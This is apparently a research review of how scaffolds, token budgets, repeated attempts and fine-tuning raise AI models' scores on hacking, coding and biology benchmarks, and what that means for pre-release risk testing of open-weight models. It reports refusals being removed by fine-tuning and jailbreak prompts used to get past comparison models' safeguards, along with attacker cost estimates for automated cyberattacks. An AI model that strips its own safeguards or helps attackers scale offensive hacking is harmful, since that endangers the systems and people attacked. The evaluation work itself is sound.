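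Much of the gain from workflow refinement seems to come from fixing parsing failures. The original agent failed an average of 2.9 of the 36 puzzles per run because the scaffold could not parse its output. After two revisions, it failed none for that reason, and total failures fell by 3.0. It also submitted fewer wrong flags but ran out of rounds more often. Continuing to nine revisions, well beyond the eight-hour budget, brought no further improvement. A developer whose scaffold already handled formatting properly would probably have gained less.

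The evidence on self-training is mixed. Wei and colleagues report that the model trained for five passes beat the original at every number of attempts, but by their failure counts it did slightly worse on a single attempt. Training for ten passes raised the number of puzzles lost to repeating the same output from 0.9 to 1.8 per run. Training on a few successes can make a model's attempts more alike, which reduces the gain from later repeated sampling.

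If the attacker cannot reset the target, they cannot use repeated sampling or prompt refinement. The best remaining method in the table is workflow refinement, which added 8 points, about a third of the gain from repeated sampling with or without prompt refinement. Raising the round limit stopped helping at 40 rounds. In one run with a limit of 60, the agent got stuck at round 5 and repeated the same message until the end. However, Wei and colleagues estimated the non-resettable case by counting single attempts at the same puzzles. They did not test a system that locks accounts or has defenders, where even the first attempt might be less successful.

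### One model in several scaffolds

Other researchers have run the same model in different existing scaffolds. Their results range from no detectable difference to a near doubling of the score.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000. On two benchmarks it compared a scaffold built for the task with a general-purpose one. The specialized scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data, and in 11 of 12 on a small set of software bugs. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using either scaffold for all models would have underrated some of them.

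A later result on CORE-Bench Hard shows how large such an error can be. The leaderboard team first reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in its specialized scaffold, CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) describes how, about a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini pointed out that the same model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The team confirmed a score of 78%. Fixing grading errors and removing one impossible task then raised the score to 95%, but this second increase came from correcting the test rather than improving the agent.

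The better result was also cheaper. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives the cost of the CORE-Agent run as $169, and its page *Claude Code* gives $87 for the other. Before the grading fixes, the four Claude models that the team tried in both scaffolds scored as follows:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
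| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Judged only by its results with CORE-Agent, the newer Opus model looks less capable than its predecessor. Kapoor suggests that Anthropic may have trained the 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may get in the way of stronger ones. The first explanation would make such a jump from changing the agent less likely for an open-weight model whose developer has no matching tool, while the second applies to any model.

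METR (2026) found no gain from running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code instead of ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, gets the result and acts again. It measured the time horizon, or how long a task a model can complete, and repeatedly resampled its data to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code scored higher than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. For GPT-5, METR compared OpenAI's Codex tool with Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions and executes the highest-rated one. Codex scored higher in 14.5% of the resamples. Raising Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

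The tasks differ, which may explain part of the disagreement, and METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests ran without a human. The baseline is probably the more important difference. METR compared Claude Code with a simple loop that already suited Opus 4.5, while the leaderboard team compared it with a scaffold that seems to have held the model back. A scaffold gain is always measured against another scaffold, so a large gain may mean only that the baseline was poor. Developers can remove the part of the headroom that comes from a poor baseline by trying a few existing scaffolds before release.

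Studies of coding agents mostly find differences that fall between these extremes. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, reports that switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. In its review of the benchmark, the group concludes that the scaffold matters as much to the score as the model's raw capabilities. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after the group upgraded its own setup in February 2026. The upgrade changed the scaffold, the test environment and the token limits together, so the rise cannot be credited to the scaffold alone.

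*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper, found smaller differences in success. With the model held fixed, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. However, the number of tokens used per solved task differed by as much as a factor of 40. For an attacker with a fixed budget, a cheaper scaffold can matter more than one with a slightly higher pass rate. If each attempt costs a fortieth as much, the same money buys forty attempts, which raises the chance of solving a task from 5% to 87%, provided the attacker can reset the task and recognize success.

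With open-weight models, part of an apparent gain can come from running the model properly. Epoch AI found that the same weights scored differently depending on which company hosted them, because some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a standard one. If the original test used a faulty setup, an outsider who fixes it will appear to have discovered new capability.

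### Why one model's gain is a poor guide to another's

If every model gained about the same amount from a better scaffold, a developer could measure the gain on an old model and add it to the new one's score. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, tested how far models keep their order when the scaffold changes, using 22 benchmarks. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and, for a large number of tasks, approaches

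V_model / (V_model + V_pairing)

Here V_model is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, and V_pairing is the variance from particular combinations of model and scaffold. If all models gained equally, V_pairing would be zero and the measure would be 1. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. Adding tasks does not reduce V_pairing. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10. A tester has to add scaffolds instead. The nine leaderboard benchmarks in their data had only two or three scaffolds each.

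They also found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. This matters for headroom because an attacker can try several scaffolds on one target. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks with each of two scaffolds, and 35 of those tasks are the same. An attacker who tries both scaffolds can then solve 65 tasks, but a developer that compares only the two scores would conclude that the second scaffold added nothing.

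### Small tests, old models and tuning

Each of the 36 puzzles in Wei and colleagues' test set is worth 2.8 points. Their confidence intervals account for variation between repeated runs but not for variation from the choice of puzzles. The 36-point jump on CORE-Bench Hard also rests on few tasks, 16 out of 45. The jump is too large to be luck, but its exact size should not be assumed to hold in other work.

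A bigger problem with the 40% figure is that there is no obvious way to apply it to harder puzzles. With one attempt and 20 rounds, the same Qwen agent solved 6.5% of Cybench and 3.3% of the New York University set. On Cybench, a 40% relative gain would add less than 3 points, while a 23-point gain would more than quadruple the score. Going from 10 to 30 rounds raised the agent's success rate from 48% to 58% on the InterCode test puzzles, but only from 5.0% to 6.3% on Cybench. Repeated sampling helped on all three sets, with diminishing returns. Easy sets leave newer models little room to improve. One that already solves 95% of InterCode can gain at most 5 points, which would reveal little about how much it could improve on harder tasks.

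Tuning on the benchmark can make gains look more general than they are. The workflow and self-training experiments used development puzzles from the same contest as the test puzzles, so the gains may not extend to a different kind of target. Kapoor and colleagues found a worse case in a customer-service benchmark, where a published scaffold contained examples taken from the test itself. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, which they had to discard. Contamination can also make the differences between scaffolds look too small, because a model that remembers a bug's fix may need little help from a scaffold. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that benchmark "increasingly contaminated".

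Tuning to the test is realistic, though, for an attacker who rehearses on a copy of the target. The measured gain is then a fair guide to what that attacker could achieve on that target, even if it overstates the general improvement in hacking skill.

### Whether stronger models gain more or less

A common view is that scaffolding compensates for a model's weaknesses and will matter less as models improve. Epoch AI reports a larger effect on weaker models, and METR's comparison found that specialized tools did no better than general-purpose scaffolds with two strong models. *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, a 2026 post by Vincenzo Iozzo, is also consistent with this view. It compared open-weight models with Anthropic's Opus at finding software bugs, first in Claude Code and then with a different harness. The open models trailed Opus on the harder targets,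 and a good harness closed most of the gap.

One open model in that test, GLM-5.1, matched Opus throughout. It has the same base model as GLM-5, and Iozzo attributes much of the difference between open models to post-training. That part of the improvement required new weights, so someone with only GLM-5 could not have obtained it through a better harness. A forecast of headroom should therefore include the harness effect but exclude the improvement from GLM-5 to GLM-5.1.

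On CORE-Bench, by contrast, the newer Opus and Sonnet models benefited more from moving to Claude Code than the older ones did. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points while Opus 4.1 lost about 9, and Sonnet 4.5 gained 18 points to Sonnet 4's 14. A model may also be too weak to use a complex scaffold at all. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Niels Provos ran a bug-hunting workflow with GLM-5.1 but found that a smaller distilled version of Qwen 3.5 could not operate it.

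These findings are compatible if scaffolds do two different jobs. Some supply what a weak model lacks, such as reminders, correct formatting and a fixed plan. A stronger model needs these less and may even do worse with them. Others give the model more freedom, with better tools and the option of starting helper agents, which a stronger model can use more effectively. No study here separates the two jobs across a wide range of models, so it is still unsettled whether scaffolds help stronger models more or less. A pre-release test that uses only a heavily scripted scaffold is most likely to underrate the strongest models, for which the release decision matters most.

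## Experiments that raise the token budget

A budget experiment keeps the model and scaffold fixed and raises the number of tokens an agent can use before it has to stop. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a series of these experiments in 2026 with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. An agent rereads its history at every step, and each rereading counts towards the total, so a 100-million-token attempt contains far less than 100 million tokens of new text.

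### Longer runs on hacking tasks

AISI's usual limit on a short hacking task is 2.5 million tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular raised their limits. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Each used its own private tasks and compared models released before November 2025 with models released during that month. AISI's scaffold used compaction, which lets an agent keep track of a longer history within the limited amount of text a model can take in at once.

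The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If each doubling adds 4 points, for example, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 17 points, and adding another 17 would take a total budget of a billion tokens. The newer models kept gaining at large budgets, while the older ones gained less.

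Single runs are still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. Most of the expense comes from repetition. At AISI's average price, running a suite of 107 tasks five times would cost about $5,350 per model, though an attacker with one target doesn't have to pay for the whole suite.

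Irregular proposed tracking the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. An attacker who can restart a task would do best to stop each run near the budget where the cost per success is lowest. A developer that tests only at that budget will learn the lowest cost per success but may miss tasks that need more tokens.

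AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must attack through a long chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) compares nine models on this range. Seven had up to 100 million tokens per run, and the two oldest, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had 10 million.

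Models kept getting further as the budget grew. With 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Mythos Preview completed 22 and finished the whole range in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version of Mythos Preview later finished it in 6 of 10. No model has finished the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks. The curves above 10 million tokens are based on only five runs for four of the models. The range is easier to attack than many real networks because it has no active defenders and does not penalize actions that would set off an alert.

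### The same experiment in software, mathematics and medicine

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested whether larger token budgets help on tasks other than hacking. They ran six models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, agents learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half they learned only that it had been saved. A run ended when the budget ran out, when another model judged that three answers in a row were essentially the same, or, in the runs with feedback, at the first fully correct answer.

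They then compared the score at the largest budget other evaluators typically use with the score at their own, higher limit:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
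| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Results vary widely between models around the two large averages, with a spread of about 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems.

AISI's public summary, *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), reports a much larger gain for software, with performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro improving by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both results can be right, because the table starts at 7.3 and 16 million tokens and most of the improvement happens below those budgets. The 25% seems to be a relative gain rather than 25 percentage points, because the summary reports 22% for mathematics and academic questions, and FrontierMath scores in the runs with feedback rose from about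 53% to 65%, a relative gain of 23%.

If a developer tested its model on software tasks with 1 million tokens, outsiders could therefore easily raise the score by using more, but if it used 16 million, they could raise it only a little, at least with this scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks and found that 69% gave no token limit, so readers often can't tell which case applies. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) considers a single score adequate when the curve is nearly flat, provided the tester used a reasonable budget.

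Longer software tasks can use far more tokens. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode work that would take a human engineer weeks.

### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

For its July analysis, AISI compared how long each task takes a skilled human with the fewest tokens any tested model had used to solve it. The data covered 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. In both sets, the relationship was roughly a power law:

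tokens needed ≈ c · h^γ

Here h is the human time, c is a constant, and the fitted exponent γ was between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore takes a model 5 to 10 times as many tokens. If a tester stops every run at B tokens, the longest task a model can finish is

h_max = (B / c)^(1/γ)

Short tasks finish well within the token limit, but long ones run out of tokens and fail even if the model has the skill to complete them. This can make the model look bad at long tasks.

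The law is only approximate. AISI illustrates it with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, but these numbers grow faster than the fitted exponent allows. With γ at most 1, going from a minute to an hour multiplies the tokens by at most 60, not by a thousand. Individual results also fall far from the trend. For example, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-suite tasks, each of eight hours or more, within 2.5 million tokens. The fit may also understate γ because it includes only tasks that some model solved, which leaves out long tasks that need more tokens than the limit allows.

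*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports a similar relationship for mathematical programming puzzles, using the average tokens per correct answer and the times of the five fastest human solvers. Most of the exponents were below 1, but the fit covers only puzzles that a model solves fairly reliably. On harder puzzles, falling reliability limited the models more than the tokens required for each success did.

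The power law helps explain why scores rise so smoothly with the logarithm of the budget. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examined tasks one at a time and found that a model's successes on a given task fall within a narrow range of token counts on a logarithmic scale. The chance of success on each task therefore climbs over that range in an S-shaped curve. If the task lengths in a suite are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from minutes to hours, each doubling of the budget brings roughly the same number of new tasks within reach. The slope of the average score then depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. Scores on a suite with few long tasks will level off once a model has solved them, even if a larger budget could still help the model with harder tasks.

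Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising token use. Models now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, and they may use more computation relative to what a human would charge for the same task. Only the second makes AI work more expensive compared with human work. A very large token budget can still cost little compared with the wages of someone with the same skills. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, or $4.25 for each hour an expert was estimated to need. Most runs at that price fail to finish, so a completed attack costs more.

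### The jump from 2 hours to 14

In its July analysis, AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the strongest models' time horizon on short hacking tasks, measured at an 80% success rate, from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Progress also appears faster with the larger budget, as the fitted trend over the past year of releases was about 60% steeper.

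Under the power law, a budget 20 times as large would allow tasks 20 to 72 times as long if tokens were the only obstacle. The measured horizons grew only six- or sevenfold, so models presumably fail on longer tasks for other reasons too.

The upper figure, a 14-hour horizon, is partly an extrapolation because it exceeds the length of every task in the suite. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. For most of those six, AISI used experts' estimates of how long a human would take instead of measured times. AISI calculates the horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against task length and finding where it falls to 80%.

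In May, AISI considered such estimates impossible without the 2.5-million-token limit, because the best models succeeded too often. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's perfect record on five of the six longest tasks, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The July estimate of 14 hours depends partly on the choice of statistical penalty, which keeps the fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when the data barely constrain it. AISI can tell from its tasks that the horizon is close to or beyond 12 hours, but not whether it is 14 hours or 30.

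The 2-hour starting figure is also uncertain. It comes from a trend fitted across several models and looks low for two models that solve nearly every eight-hour task within the smaller budget. There is good evidence that a larger budget reveals much more ability, since the effect also appears in the raw success rates and on the cyber ranges, but the exact sevenfold increase is much less certain.

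### Where the curves level off

All six models stopped improving on HealthBench within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. More computation seems to help most on tasks where an agent can test its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and a medical conversation gives it no way to do so.

The stopping rules may also have contributed to the flat curve. In the HealthBench runs without feedback, every run ended before using up its 10 million tokens because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer. The curve therefore shows that these models ran out of new answers with this scaffold, but it is weak evidence of what 10 million tokens of productive work would achieve. When McFadyen and colleagues scored each HealthBench answer as a pass or fail and divided the same budget among ten separate attempts, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%.

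Claims that a curve is still rising need similar care. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if it grew at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget, which is 0.3 points for the doubling. The hacking suite has 71 tasks with five runs each, so two successes during that doubling, out of 355 runs, are enough for a model to count as still improving. All ten models tested on that suite met this threshold at 50 million tokens, including OpenAI's o3 from April 2025.

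The size of the gain distinguishes older from newer models better. Newer models' curves generally climbed faster on the hacking suite, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the link with release date was weak or absent. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress early, apparently because it lacked the ability to continue, while the newest model levelled off because it had completed most of the steps.

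Much of the improvement between generations came from solving tasks that earlier models could not solve at any tested budget. In the statistical fit for the hacking suite, the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to solve a task of average difficulty in at least two of its runs. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. But AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

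*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found no consistent trend over time in the gain per token, although the largest useful budget grew. Performance levelled off in every period of model releases. Models with more training did gain more per token on harder, longer tasks, which is broadly consistent with AISI's hacking results. A newer model may therefore not gain more from a larger budget on every kind of task, but for long attacks it is safer for a developer to assume that it will.

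### What open-weight models do with a large budget

Every model in the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues was closed, including the ten tested on the hacking suite and the five tested on The Last Ones. The evidence on open-weight models comes from separate tests, most of which used only one token budget.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from China and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI reports that each open model still matched the same closed model with 50 million tokens per task and the full suite of 96 tasks. This suggests that the open models gained about as much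 from the larger budget as the closed models they matched, although AISI gives no separate scores for that budget.

The match did not hold on longer attacks. With up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they had trouble following a long plan. A better scaffold might fix the second problem, and AISI made no special effort to maximize either model's performance.

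A stronger open-weight model soon got further. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covered Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI shortly before its planned open-weight release. With 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the range in one run out of ten. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. If an attacker could reset the network, needing ten runs per completed attack would not be a serious obstacle, because ten runs would cost $850 even at Opus 4.6's price of $85 each.

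CAISI's tests are hard to place on AISI's curves because the two institutes count tokens differently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens on its capture-the-flag tasks. Each output token counts as 1, each new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, new or reread, adds another 0.02. A run with 200,000 output tokens and 10 million input tokens, 400,000 of them new, would use 492,000 weighted tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues would count it as 10.2 million. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of CAISI's tasks, but CAISI used only one budget, so the result doesn't show how much a larger one would add.

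The widest comparison of open-weight models under different limits tests a defensive skill. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on 50 tasks in which an agent reads a report about an intrusion and writes a rule to detect it. The benchmark normally allows 70 messages and gives a score of zero to any run that reaches the limit, even if the agent has completed most of the work. With 70 messages, DeepSeek-v4-flash hit the limit in 12 of its 50 runs and scored 0.51 on average. Raising the limit to as many as 300 messages increased its average score to 0.62.

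An outsider could get that improvement by changing one number, but the improvement reflects the harsh scoring rule as much as better search. Luck also affects which runs hit a limit. Two runs of the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash each reached the 250-message limit without finishing. When Garg and colleagues repeated the tasks with a limit of 500, the model finished in 91 and 60 messages, so a fresh start with the original limit would have worked just as well.

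Results from closed models therefore apply only partly to open-weight models. AISI first saw models make good use of very large token budgets in November 2025, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro now match closed models from that month or later on short tasks. Their developers can't assume that performance will level off early as the budget grows, as it did for older models. But GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 on short tasks and fell well behind it on a long one, so a closed model that matches an open-weight model at a small budget may not predict its performance at a large one. A developer can measure the difference directly, at modest cost if the range already exists. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so ten runs of each would cost less than $500.

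## Worst-case tests by developers before release

In most published worst-case tests, developers train the model further and see how dangerous it becomes, but don't measure capability curves. That would be enough for a release decision if further training raised the model's scores at least as much as later search and scaffolding could. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss includes enough detail to check whether it does.

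### OpenAI's simulated adversary

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise, specialist data, a good system for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful outputs) and a seven-figure US dollar compute budget, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. It simulated this attacker using its own training software, which is probably better than most attackers could get.

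The researchers found that further training could remove almost all of the model's refusals while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, and ran every test at the model's highest reasoning setting.

OpenAI compared the results with two yardsticks, the first of which was its closed model o3. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, includes a danger level called High. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both biology and hacking, so a version of gpt-oss that scored below o3 would presumably be below High too. The margin for error was smaller in biology, where OpenAI already treated another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

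The other point of comparison was the best open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. This comparison measures marginal risk, which Wallace and colleagues emphasized more than OpenAI had in its earlier releases because a developer has few ways to intervene after publishing a model's weights.

### Biology results, and one test of voting

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to browse the web while answering, using existing question sets, specialist data and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. Its four internal tests gave these results for the fine-tuned model:

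| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers) | about 20% | lower | within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | one point higher | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | lower | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | lower | clearly above all three |

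The fine-tuned model easily beat the expert baseline on the long written answers but fell short of it on both tests of finding errors in protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested on ProtocolQA scored below even the median expert's 42%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

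The comparison models did not get the same treatment as gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned none of them, and in its internal tests the three open-weight models had no browser. It used jailbreak prompts to get around their refusals, and included the commercial service Perplexity Deep Research as a rough guide to what DeepSeek R1 could do with browsing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other models' worst cases. This makes the marginal-risk comparison more cautious, because gpt-oss looks further ahead of the other models than it was. However, the other models' scores are too low to serve as estimates of how dangerous those models could become.

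The baseline for judging the marginal risk of gpt-oss also changed during testing. At first the main comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI concluded from further tests that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The estimated marginal risk had fallen because other open-weight models had improved, although the gpt-oss weights were no less dangerous than before.

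The only biology experiment with search used majority voting on the Tacit Knowledge questions. Adding votes did not raise the score, and Wallace and colleagues suggest that voting is not an effective way to improve the model's performance. The result fits the theory of voting but is little evidence about other kinds of search, such as checking candidate answers against the literature or letting an agent research a problem for hours.

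It also comes from a less informative test. The fine-tuned model was furthest from the experts at finding errors in protocols, where it had to write its own answers, so a simple vote doesn't apply. The paper has no curve showing whether more computation would have narrowed that gap.

The biology results also don't separate the effects of training from those of scaffolding. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding the browser. A browser is part of the scaffold, and an outsider can attach one to the published weights without training, although training may help the model use it better. Some of the apparent gain from fine-tuning is therefore headroom in the sense used here, but Wallace and colleagues don't report how much.

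### Hacking results, with up to hundreds of attempts

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a terminal and a browser. It kept a set of professional-level challenges and five simulated networks for the final test. It blocked websites that contained solutions.

All this training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error, and left it below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused a hacking task, so removing refusals could not help. The browser didn't help much either. The fine-tuned agent left it unused in 74% of its attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%.

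Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, misjudged how long its tools would run before timing out, made formatting errors and gave up on promising approaches too early. They reason that gpt-oss had already received extensive training in general agent skills, so a little more hacking practice was unlikely to change much.

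That is a good explanation of why fine-tuning failed, but it is less reassuring about scaffolding. A scaffold can enforce time limits, keep an agent from quitting and repair badly formatted commands, as Wei and colleagues' refined workflow did. gpt-oss may well have had easy gains of this kind left.

OpenAI tried a few other ways of improving the hacking score. In one, the model proposed several next steps at each point and chose among them. This helped only slightly, perhaps because a model that can't find a good step often can't recognize one either. OpenAI also tried training the model on successful examples from a stronger model and giving it repeated attempts. According to the paper, none of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. OpenAI describes its work on scaffolding as brief.

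The four-point limit presumably refers to modest numbers of attempts, because the paper also projects a much larger gain from repetition. Its authors fitted this curve to the results on professional challenges:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and an α below 1 reduces the value of extra attempts. When α = 1, this is the standard formula for independent attempts. The fit predicts that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%.

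A figure caption in the same paper gives hundreds of attempts for a different target, a "professional human level" of 50%. The two statements agree only loosely. If α is at most 1, the formula needs at most 184 attempts to reach 50%, half the 367 it needs for 75%. With α = 0.5, it needs about 92. The formula also approaches 100% as attempts increase, like the power law for coverage, so the exact figure of 367 is not very reliable.

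Even so, the projected gain from repetition is far larger than the gain from fine-tuning. OpenAI's baseline probably already included some repetition, because the paper calculates its error bars from pass@12.

The imagined adversary could easily afford the extra attempts. AISI later paid an average of $10 for each long run on hacking tasks. At that price, 367 attempts would cost $3,670, less than 0.4% of a $1 million budget. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced actor might be able to make that many attempts in a sandbox, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but they expect the number to deter somebody who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. The projection therefore matters mainly for tasks that an attacker can reset.

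The zeros on the simulated networks are harder to interpret. Twelve straight failures on one network, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 22%. Failure on all five networks is stronger evidence than failure on one, but it can't distinguish a model that will never succeed from one that would succeed with ten times the budget. AISI later found models of the second kind on The Last Ones, but OpenAI's paper doesn't plot performance against token budget.

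### Outside review and an unpublished threshold

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. For instance, it added training data on protocol errors and reported testing stronger scaffolds.

In October 2025, METR published an account of its part. It had made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. METR thinks OpenAI at least partly addressed all six urgent ones.

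OpenAI wanted the review to produce recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, which excluded a long effort to build better agents. The reviewers based their advice on an early draft and on results from fine-tuning a different model, o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, but says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

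One urgent request was for plots showing how biology and hacking scores change with more computation at inference time. METR says that OpenAI supplied these for one evaluation, the one where voting gave a flat curve. The published paper also plots results from repeated attempts at the hacking challenges, though METR doesn't count that plot. Neither plot covers ProtocolQA. METR had singled out that test because o3, which was close to OpenAI's High threshold, beat the experts on the three other biology tests OpenAI used at the time. A rising curve on ProtocolQA could have mattered more to the decision than one on any other test.

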